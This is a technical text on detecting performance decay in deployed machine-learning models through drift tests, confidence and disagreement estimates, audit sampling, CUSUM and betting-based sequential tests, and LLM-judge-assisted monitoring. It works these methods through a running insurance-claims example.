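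The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged every batch, changed or not. Some columns held identifiers, which can differ completely between two samples for reasons unrelated to the system, so an operator should remove serial numbers and dates before running such tests. In the study, the tests also used an artificial outcome column alongside the inputs. An operator who has only inputs might get worse results, although the model's own predictions could serve as an extra column.

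These methods are still in use. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares Kolmogorov–Smirnov and classifier tests on simulated data, and *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) proposes a learned test that works well on data with many dimensions and detects shifts in natural photographs. A more sensitive test would have found the leaning sixes sooner, but greater sensitivity helps only with detecting change.

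### Why inputs alone can't reveal the errors

No test on inputs alone can always tell a harmful shift from a harmless one. In the insurer's case, the scorecard is wrong on 4% of all claims if the extra claims under "other" are of a familiar kind, and on 5.8% if they are of the new kind. The forms could be exactly the same either way, with only the right answers differing, so a test on the forms alone would give the same result.

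A monitor without checked answers for this year's claims can use only the forms, the scorecard and last year's records. These are identical in the two worlds, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in both, even if it makes some choices at random. An alarm that would be correct in the second world would be false in the first. The true error rates are 1.8 percentage points apart, so any estimate of the error rate must be wrong by at least 0.9 points in one of the worlds. If every right answer were reversed in the second world, the true rates would be 4% and 96%, and any estimate would be wrong by at least 46 points in one of them.

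Working out a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs requires either some checked answers or an assumption about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if the assumptions, the old data and the new inputs together leave just one possibility for P(y given x), which is how often each answer is right for a given input.

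Two reasonable assumptions can lead to different estimates. In the flu example, ten people in a hundred had flu. Eight of those ten had a fever, and so did nine people without flu. A clinic that treats everyone with a fever as a flu case, and nobody else, would make 11 mistakes per hundred patients. Suppose the share of patients with a fever then rises from 17% to 31%.

If the cause is an epidemic, this is label shift. Flu still produces a fever in 80% of cases, so 30 people in a hundred must now have flu. The clinic misses six of them and wrongly treats seven others, which makes 13 mistakes. If instead a new advice line is sending more people with fevers to the clinic, and the same fraction of them have flu as before, this is covariate shift, and the clinic makes about 18 mistakes per hundred patients. Someone who knows only that 31% of patients have a fever can't tell which figure is right.

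Leest and colleagues measured what a wrong assumption costs, using their model of which customers would leave a music service. In one simulation, customers listened less. In another, a failed lookup replaced half of the listening records with zeros. They compared three ways of estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed departures against false predictions of departure. These are the average errors in the estimates:

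| What really happened | Assume no change | Assume the mix of customers changed | Assume only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The lookup failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was correct. When the assumption was wrong, or when both changes happened together, reusing the old score would have been better.

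### Estimating errors from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's error rate on new cases. The operator takes old cases with checked answers and chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of those cases below it equals the model's error rate on them. The operator then uses the share of new cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate. The method assumes that the two shares stay equal on new cases, but the cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

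The insurer's scorecard has no confidence score, but the distance between a claim's total and the pass mark could be used instead. Suppose 4% of last year's totals were within three points of the pass mark, and the scorecard's error rate was also 4%. If 110 of today's 2,000 totals are that close, the estimated error rate is 5.5%.

For the estimate to reach the true rate of 5.8%, 40 of the 100 new claims would have to be within three points of the pass mark. If their totals are distributed like those of the other claims, only four will be, and the estimate will stay at 4%. The method therefore works when a system's confidence falls as its errors increase, but it misses the errors that make a system brittle, which occur without a drop in confidence.

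Garg and colleagues compared the method with four others, two of which appear below. One takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy, and the other uses disagreement between two copies of the model. These are the average errors in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, after adjusting the models' confidence on familiar data:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
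|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected in new ways (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Altered images of familiar subtypes (Living-17) | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| New subtypes (Living-17) | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate in every row. In the last two rows, the classes were the same but the subtypes within them were new, as when a classifier that recognizes dogs is tested on breeds missing from its training data. The insurer's new claims under "other" most resemble this case, where even thresholded confidence was wrong by 11 to 18 points, too large an error for it to detect a rise of 1.8 points.

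The paper also analyses a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. In this model, thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly as the shortcut becomes less useful, but overestimates it if the values of the reliable feature move closer to the boundary between the classes.

Other researchers have tried to get more information from a model's outputs. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares 12 measures based on confidence, how widely the predictions spread across the classes, or both. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods rely only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased when the data shifts. It uses a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This could help if the second model makes different mistakes, but the operator has to assume that that model still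 works on the new cases.

### Estimating errors from disagreement

The disagreement method in the table trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. It assumes that the share of copies giving an answer equals the probability that the answer is right. Suppose 70% of copies would approve a type of claim, and 70% of such claims deserve payment. Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of these claims. A single copy wrongly approves 0.7 × 0.3 of them and wrongly refuses 0.3 × 0.7, so its error rate is also 42%. If the share of claims that deserve payment falls to 50%, the error rate rises to 50%, but the copies still disagree on 42%.

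Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to raise an alarm rather than to estimate an error rate. Their algorithm, D3M, has three stages:

1. **Train.** Train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The average prediction is the model's answer, and random draws from the range give slightly different versions of the model.
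2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of familiar cases that the network did not train on. Draw 5,000 sets of predictions, find how often each differs from the model's answers, and record the highest rate. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how high the maximum usually goes.
3. **Deploy.** Calculate the maximum disagreement for a live batch of the same size. Raise an alarm if it reaches the upper quantile of the recorded values, such as the level that only 10% of familiar batches exceed.

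Suppose each batch has 50 cases, and only 10% of familiar batches have a maximum disagreement above 12 cases. If one version of the model disagrees with the main answers on 17 cases in a live batch, D3M raises an alarm. It uses the maximum to detect whether any plausible version would treat the new cases differently. If the training data determines the answers to the new cases, the versions should mostly agree.

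The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The models predicted heart disease at new hospitals, classified a new set of everyday photographs, and looked for cancer in tissue samples from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches each method flagged. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that retrains models during monitoring. The last column gives results for a test that looks for a change in the model's outputs, as in *Failing Loudly*.

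| Data | Cases in batch | D3M | Detectron | Test on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue samples | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue samples | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M flagged at least 99% of batches of 200 on all three datasets. Its detection rate was usually close to Detectron's, but unlike Detectron, it doesn't need the training data after release, which helps when that data is private medical records. On the heart disease data, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones did better than either method, flagging 98% of batches of 50.

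D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50 on heart disease. The averages exclude the runs with a false alarm rate of 10% or more on familiar data. An operator can do the same check before release, but should expect to spend time finding settings that pass it.

Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict who would die within 14 days. They trained a model on the earlier records and tracked its performance in half-year periods up to 2021. The death rate rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020, but the model's performance hardly changed throughout. D3M raised few alarms, and some of the other methods raised more.

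In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. The model's performance fell clearly, and all the methods flagged the larger changes. The first test is better evidence for D3M, because almost any method for detecting shift would detect such a large change in age.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, which excludes concept shift, and that the family of models includes the true rule. Under these assumptions, if the model's error rate rises, the true rule is an alternative that fits the old data and disagrees with the model more often on the new data. D3M can detect the change by finding such an alternative, although it may not find one. The paper proves that when the alternatives disagree with the model at least as much on familiar cases as on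 new ones, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. A more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

The paper's proof that more disagreement implies more errors relies on a condition that no real shift can meet. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the share of any set of cases can change and ε is the error rate on familiar cases. The cases on which two models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ. For the insurer, κ is 5 points and ε is 4, so disagreement would have to rise by 18 points when it can rise by at most 5. An alarm from D3M therefore means that an equally plausible model would decide these cases differently, which is a good reason to check some answers but doesn't prove that errors have increased.

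*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes other recent attempts to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the original model's errors. This method can fail if the second model is also wrong about unfamiliar cases. Prinster and colleagues use a test that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when the shift is harmful.

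### Matching the method to the expected shift

Since every method depends on an assumption, the operator should choose one by asking which changes are likely and what would stay the same.

| Expected change | Suitable method | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of case become more or less common | Reweight old cases with checked answers | The right answer for each input |
| One answer becomes more common, as in an epidemic | Test the model's outputs, then reweight old cases by their answers | The inputs that each answer produces |
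| A field breaks | Test each field, then reproduce the fault on old cases | The true facts behind the records |
| Familiar cases become harder, as with blurred photographs | Thresholded confidence | The match between low confidence and error |
| New cases on which plausible models could differ | D3M or Detectron | The right answer for each input |
| The right answer changes for the same input | Check some answers | Nothing |

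Estimates based on confidence are weakest for new kinds of claim, which worry the insurer most. It would do better to run chi-squared tests on its headings and have investigators check claims under any heading that grows. If they used one day's 50 checks on claims under "other", they would expect to find about eight wrong decisions, compared with two at last year's error rate. Rabanser and colleagues did something similar with the images their classifier rated most likely to be new. They could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones by checking the model's answers on 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

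### How many tests the staff can handle

Each extra test makes a false alarm more likely. If the insurer runs k tests a day and each has a false alarm rate of α, it should expect kα false alarms a day. The form's 20 fields make 190 pairs, so testing every field and every pair would take 210 tests.

| Tests a day | False alarms a year at 5% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 365 | 7 |
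| 210 | 3,833 | 77 |

Running 20 daily tests at the usual 5% level would produce an average of one false alarm a day even if nothing changed. If investigators spend a day's 50 checks on each alarm, these false alarms would take up all their time. The insurer should first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then calculate the rate each test needs. For one a year from 20 daily tests, each test needs a false alarm rate of 1/(365 × 20), or about 0.014%.

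Stricter limits also make small shifts harder to detect. The chi-squared result of 45 would be flagged under any of these limits. But with 50 new claims a day instead of 100, the result would be about 11, with a p-value of 0.36%. A single test at 5% would flag this, but 20 tests with a Bonferroni correction would not, because the correction lowers the limit for each test to 0.25%. Testing a week's claims together would raise the result to about 79, well above the limit, but could delay detection by up to a week.

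These calculations assume that claims are independent. A storm can bring 40 similar claims from one town, but the test will treat them as 40 independent claims. The insurer can allow for this by running its tests on each day of last year and seeing how often they would have raised an alarm. It should also set a minimum change that triggers an alarm, so that large samples don't set one off over a difference of half a percentage point.

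Even then, each daily test adds another chance of a false alarm. Some methods limit the false alarm rate over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that monitors the error rate itself, combining a model's predictions of the right answers with a small number of checked answers.

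## Measuring errors over time with a few checked answers

The most direct way to find out whether errors have increased is to count them. The insurer's investigators can fully check 50 claims a day, or one in 40, so the insurer has to decide which claims to check and how many errors should raise an alarm.

### Drawing the audit sample

The simplest audit checks a random sample of 50 of the day's 2,000 claims. Every claim has the same chance of selection, so on average the share of wrong decisions in the sample equals the share in the whole stream. But an estimate from one day's sample is very imprecise. At the current error rate of 5.8%, its standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and the sample will contain about three errors and only two or three claims of the new kind.

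The insurer can learn more about a small group by setting a quota of claims to check from it. A random sample would include about seven claims under "other", and the insurer could raise that to 20. Investigators can also check a larger share of the claims flagged by a novelty detector. Suppose the detector flags 475 claims, as before, by catching 95% of novel claims and wrongly flagging 20% of familiar ones. The investigators check 30 of the flagged claims and 20 of the other 1,525. On average, they will find that the scorecard was wrong on 11.2% of the flagged claims and 4.1% of the rest.

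A plain average over the 50 checks would be 8.4%, which is too high because flagged claims are overrepresented in the sample. To correct this, the insurer weights each check by the number of claims it represents, which is 475/30, or about 16, for a flagged claim and 1,525/20, or about 76, for an unflagged one. The weighted average is 5.8%. With this sample, the insurer finds about four errors a day instead of three, but its estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Every claim also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that is never checked.

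*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, where a model decides which images need a human review for low quality. Reviewers see every image the model refers to them but only a sample of those it passes, so the company records each image's chance of being audited and uses it to weight the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers find 850 bad images among those referred and three more when they audit one in 50 of those passed. Those three represent about 150 bad images, so the model missed about 15% of the 1,000 in total. Without weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 0.4%.

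### How many checks the insurer needs

Suppose the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from an error rate of p₀ to p₁, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests once, the number of checks it needs is about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Claims that investigators check | Error rate before | Error rate now | Checks needed | Time at 50 a day |
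|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random claims | 4% | 5.8% | 830 | 17 days |
| Flagged claims | 4% | 11.2% | 67 | Under two days |
| Flagged claims, stricter threshold | 4% | 31% | 9 | Under a day |

The last row uses the threshold at which the detector flags only 1% of familiar claims and catches 56 of 100 novel ones. The formula is too rough for such a small sample, so the sample size of nine comes from exact probabilities. The insurer would raise an alarm if the scorecard got at least two of the nine claims wrong.

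All three rows assume the investigators are always right, claims are independent, and the insurer knows the old error rate exactly. The last two also assume that the detector's flags are unrelated to errors within each kind of claim. In practice, a detector may flag the harder familiar claims. If the scorecard were wrong on 8% of those, the error rate among flagged claims would rise from 8% to 14.4%, and the insurer would need about 134 checks. The insurer should therefore measure the old error rate among flagged claims rather than assume it was 4%. It also needs to keep checking some random claims, since a sample of flagged claims would miss errors in those that look familiar.

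### Answers that come late or never

The insurer can check a claim within a day, but a lender that predicts default within 12 months may have to wait a year to check a prediction. It learns of a default when it happens, but can't confirm that a borrower has avoided default until the year is over. If the lender counted only the loans with known outcomes after three months, every one would be a default. It should instead wait until all the loans from a given month are a year old, which adds a year to the detection delay. Missed payments in the first few months could give an earlier signal, but they are only a proxy for default.

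Some answers never arrive because the system's own decision prevents them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial.

 

Researchers call these selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in lending and admissions, where lenders and schools see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that treatment decisions after cardiac arrest determine which patients' recoveries doctors observe.

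Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants, and four of those 80 default. Those four approvals were wrong, but the lender doesn't know how many of its 20 refusals were also wrong, so its error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. It could narrow this range by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting the losses. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the risk of extreme losses, and ranks hidden outcomes by how much checking each one would reduce the uncertainty relative to the cost of checking it.

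The insurer can avoid this problem, because investigators can check a refused claim as easily as a paid one. Relying on complaints would create it, because customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about wrong payments. Automation can also remove checks that people used to make as part of their work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists stop reporting the X-rays a system calls normal, hospitals can no longer audit discrepancies in the usual way. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

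### Why daily tests cause false alarms

The 830 checks in the table are for a single test at the end. A manager might instead run the test every evening on all the claims checked so far, and raise an alarm at the first significant result. If the error rate stays at 4%, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 17 evenings is roughly 20%. It would be 58% if the tests were independent, but it is lower because they share most of their data. If the manager never stops testing, a false alarm is eventually certain.

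*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) used simulated data to show that repeating an ordinary test as data arrive raises the false alarm rate. A test set to a 10% false alarm rate kept to that rate when run once, but soon exceeded it when run repeatedly as up to 1,000 cases arrived. Dividing the 10% among the repeated tests prevents this, but it makes real changes slower to detect because it ignores the data that the tests share.

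### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. The insurer gives each checked claim a score and keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

To detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5.8%, a monitor keeps a running sum, adding ln(0.058/0.04), or 0.37, for each wrong decision and ln(0.942/0.96), or −0.019, for each right one. About 20 right decisions therefore cancel one wrong one. At an error rate of 4%, the sum tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 5.8%, it rises by an average of 0.0037 per check until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm.

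A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. By a standard approximation, a limit of about 4 gives the insurer an average of one false alarm a year and an average delay of about 860 checks, or 17 days. If investigators check only flagged claims, with scores chosen for a rise to 11.2%, a limit of about 6 gives the same false alarm rate and a delay of about 120 checks, or two to three days.

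### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each check, stakes 1.875% of the money on the scorecard's decision being wrong, at odds of 24 to 1. These odds are fair if the error rate is exactly 4%. Each wrong decision multiplies the money by 1.45, and each right one multiplies it by 0.98125.

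If the error rate is 4% or lower, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however long the gambler plays. The insurer can therefore look at the gambler's money after every check and raise an alarm when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, writes the multiplier as 1 + λ(L − τ), where L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, τ is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is r and the gambler chooses the best bet, the logarithm of the money grows by an average per check of

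r × ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

For the insurer this is 0.0037, so £1 takes a little over 800 checks on average to become £20. About half of such tests would raise the alarm within 13 days of the change, and 80% within 25 days. The single test needed 17 days to reach 80%, so being able to look at any time adds about a week. The best bet depends on the new error rate, which the insurer won't know in advance, so Cao divides the money among many different bets.

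The delay depends heavily on the acceptable error rate. If the insurer accepts 5% instead of 4%, the growth rate falls to 0.00064 and the average delay rises to more than 4,600 checks, or about three months.

These calculations assume that the change happens as the gambler starts. After a year at 4%, almost all the money would be gone, and the gambler could not win it back in any reasonable time. Giving the gambler a new £1 whenever the money falls below £1 solves this. This is the CUSUM in another form, since 0.37 and −0.019 are the logarithms of 1.45 and 0.98125. The guarantee becomes weaker, because a gambler with an endless supply of new money will eventually win by luck. If the alarm limit is £A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A checks, and usually much longer.

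Betting can also produce a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that the insurer recalculates after every check. The insurer imagines a separate gambler betting against each possible error rate, and the range includes every rate whose gambler has never reached £20. There is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true rate after every check, not just after one chosen in advance.

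### Tracking risk against a stated tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the original error rate from cases with checked answers.
2. Update a lower bound on the live error rate as new checked answers arrive, singly or in delayed batches.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

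The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It can track any loss with a known maximum. The insurer's operating domain limits claims to £2,000, so the insurer could track the money it loses through errors.

The upper bound matters because the old error rate is an estimate. If the insurer's 4% came from 1,000 checked claims, the 97.5% upper bound would be about 5.2%, and a rise to 5% could never trigger an alarm, even with zero tolerance. With a year of audits (18,250 claims), the bound would be about 4.3%.

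Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and tested whether various distortions raised its error rate by more than 10 points. Of these, only shifting the digits within the image consistently did so, although to a person it looks like one of the mildest changes. In another experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

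When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the insurer's error rate is 4% for 100 days and then rises to 5.8%, the average takes another 125 days to pass 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also builds ranges backwards from the newest data, so that a long good period doesn't dilute recent errors. Its expected detection delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

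### Using the inputs to decide when to check

When checks are rare, waiting for the next one adds to the delay in detecting a change. If an operator checks every hundredth case, a change just after one check will go unseen for 99 cases. Cao proves that any rule that schedules checks using only the results of earlier ones has a worst-case wait of about 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases checked. This wait is added to the time needed to gather evidence. For the insurer it is 40 claims, or about half an hour, but for an operator that checks one case in 1,000 it would be about 1,000 cases.

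Cao's solution is to monitor the inputs, which can be observed without checking any answers, and start checking every case when they look unusual. The alarm still depends only on the checked answers, which matters because equally large changes in the inputs can have opposite effects on the error rate. When Cao applied an income model trained in California to two other places with similar input shifts, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

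Across two tasks using US survey data, the best rule without this trigger took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful input shifts. But the trigger set off checks on more than 99% of cases in Washington, where nothing was wrong. For the insurer, that would mean checking almost 2,000 claims a day instead of 50. The trigger also did badly when the answers changed but the inputs did not. With a budget of one check per 500 cases, it missed the change in all 500 trials on one task, while a rule that used only earlier checks missed it in two trials. Cao therefore suggests running both rules.

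### Correcting a machine judge with a few true answers

An operator may be able to get rough answers for every case from a second model. The insurer could have a language model decide each claim afresh, and count a disagreement with the scorecard as a judged error. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed prediction-powered risk monitoring, which uses a few true answers to correct such a judge. The estimated error rate is

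η × (judged error rate on unchecked cases) + (true error rate on checked cases − η × judged error rate on checked cases)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds errors in 7% of the unchecked claims. Among 50 checked claims, it finds four errors (8%), while the investigators find three (6%). The judge was two points too high on the checked claims, so the estimate is 7% − 2%, or 5%.

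If the checked cases are a random sample of the stream, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. Zhang and colleagues then apply a confidence sequence to the estimate, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, and prove the same kind of limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the judge's quality.

An accurate judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the insurer's judge misses errors on 1% of all claims and wrongly reports errors on another 1%. With η at 1, 50 checks are then as precise as about 128 without a judge. If both figures are 3%, the judge is still right on 94% of claims, but 50 checks are only as precise as about 44 without it. Errors are so rare that a judge has to be very accurate to help. Zhang and colleagues therefore use earlier data to adjust η, which reduces the reliance on a weak judge. Even so, the method has to allow for a wider range of possible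 estimates, which can cancel the gain from a judge that improves precision only slightly.

Their experiments usually had one checked answer and 15 unchecked cases at each time step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than many operators would want. In the first case study, they gradually added noise to photographs until a classifier's error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and checked answers alone at about step 800. A method with no checked answers never raised an alarm. When they used the classifier's own confidence to judge its answers, the alarm also came at about step 760, compared with 790 for checked answers alone.

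In the second case study, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions that became harder from step 200, and its error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. With checked answers alone, the alarm came at about step 530. These are the average alarm times with different language models as the judge:

| Judge | Fixed η | Adjusted η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
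| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge gave almost no benefit with a fixed η. The best one reduced the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. The third case study was about when a radio receiver should measure its channel again. The checked answers were pilot symbols, which are signals whose content is known in advance. Prediction-powered monitoring again did better than the alternatives.

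*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines occasional true answers with a second model in a betting-style test. On data about forest types, this test detected excess risk much faster than one that used only the true answers.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

The insurer's judge may have learned from the same past claims as the scorecard. Suppose it is always right about familiar claims but agrees with the scorecard on every new kind of claim. It then finds the 76 errors on familiar claims and none of the 40 on new ones, so it reports an error rate of 3.8%. An insurer that relied on the judge alone would think the scorecard had improved since last year.

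The true answers correct this on average. The judge misses an error in two of every 100 claims, so the correction adds two points and brings the estimate to 5.8%. But only the random checks can find these errors, and on about 36% of days the 50 checks will include none of them, so that day's estimate will be 3.8%. The correction also has to come from current claims, because the insurer would have found nothing to correct if it had measured the judge's accuracy only on last year's claims.

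Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded a less accurate one, it overestimated that model's accuracy because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

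Adding more judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found it only about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built for marking tended to be wrong in the same places as general language models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that shared blind spots can inflate the measured quality of clinical text.

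*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and lets these rates differ between groups. This would help the insurer if it had already recognised the new claims as a group and checked some of them. Otherwise, the insurer should send investigators a share of the flagged claims, which the judge is most likely to get wrong, and weight the results as before.

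### How quickly systems decay in practice

The widely repeated figure that 91% of models get worse over time comes from a study by Vela and colleagues of 128 model-dataset pairs. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the figure doesn't estimate how many medical systems will decay, and treats decay as a risk rather than a certainty. Recent measurements range from almost no change in a year to serious losses within months.

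The steadiest results come from health data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten types of model on a 2022 US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack, then applied the unchanged models to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. Every model's AUROC, including that of a readable additive model, stayed within 0.002 of its earlier value. The comparison spans only one year.

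*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* covers a longer period in Hong Kong's public hospitals. The researchers trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested each one on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best model was trained on 2013 data, so newer data was not always better.

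Other clinical models declined more. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares training methods at two US health systems. At Duke, one of the two, a model trained on a single year's data declined by 11.5% within two years, while one designed to withstand drift declined by 2.6%.

Systems that face opponents can lose accuracy quickly. Criminals use programs to generate web addresses for malicious software, and keep changing those programs. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors on addresses from later years and found that even those trained on data from 2023 missed many more malicious addresses after one or two years. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Even the best retrained model scored only 0.22 in the last period. *PDx* (2025) also reports that loan default models performed significantly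 worse over time if developers did not update them, whichever type of model they started with.

Tests on inputs can miss such a decline. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) follows a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for up to two monthly steps, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell sharply in the second. The population stability index and the share of missing values did not explain the fall, and the operator could detect it only after learning which customers had left.

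A model's AUROC can also stay stable while its predicted risks become inaccurate, because AUROC measures only ranking. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines intensive care records from 2010 to 2020 in Silesia, Poland. A model built on earlier patients still ranked later ones well, but it predicted too many deaths in the final fifth of the period. Hospitals could correct this by adjusting the overall level of predicted risk without refitting the whole model. Until they did, any decision based on a fixed risk threshold would have affected more patients than intended.

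*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates these two kinds of decay using 1.3 million US mortgages. The models predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, but the model may still rank them correctly. Xu compared a model retrained every January with one frozen in 2015, following both from January 2016 to August 2025. An alarm for the overall level of early repayment went off for both models in January 2018, so yearly retraining had not prevented the problem.

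For ranking, Xu used a betting-style test of whether the link between score and outcome had weakened beyond the tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. It gave no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule compares confidence sequences that start in different months and raises an alarm when they have no value in common. It detected a weaker link in the frozen model in April 2018 and a stronger one in the retrained model in August 2019. In simulations with a constant link, the rule gave a false alarm for the frozen model less than 2% of the time. A constant link could account for about 70% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUROC, so a manager who reacted to every dip would often have been reacting to chance or a change in the mix of loans.

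Some failures in the field have nothing to do with a model's accuracy. If a program stops producing answers, an audit of its answers will miss the problem. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes three such failures among 17 imaging programs at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count fell to zero for two of the programs, in one case because staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the program. A third program, which outlines arteries for 3D images, often crashed on the large, thinly sliced images from new scanners. Specialists then had to draw the outlines themselves, and the typical turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

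## Acting on an alarm and checking the monitor itself

An alarm tells the insurer only that a number has crossed a limit. The cause may be a new kind of claim, but it may also be a blank field or a faulty software update, and retraining the scorecard would fix neither. The staff should therefore take four steps in order:

1. Rule out a broken data feed or a software change.
2. Find the group of claims affected.
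3. Limit the harm.
4. Choose a lasting repair.

When mistakes can injure people, limiting the harm comes first. A company whose cars are blocking fire engines should stop sending out cars and look for the cause afterwards.

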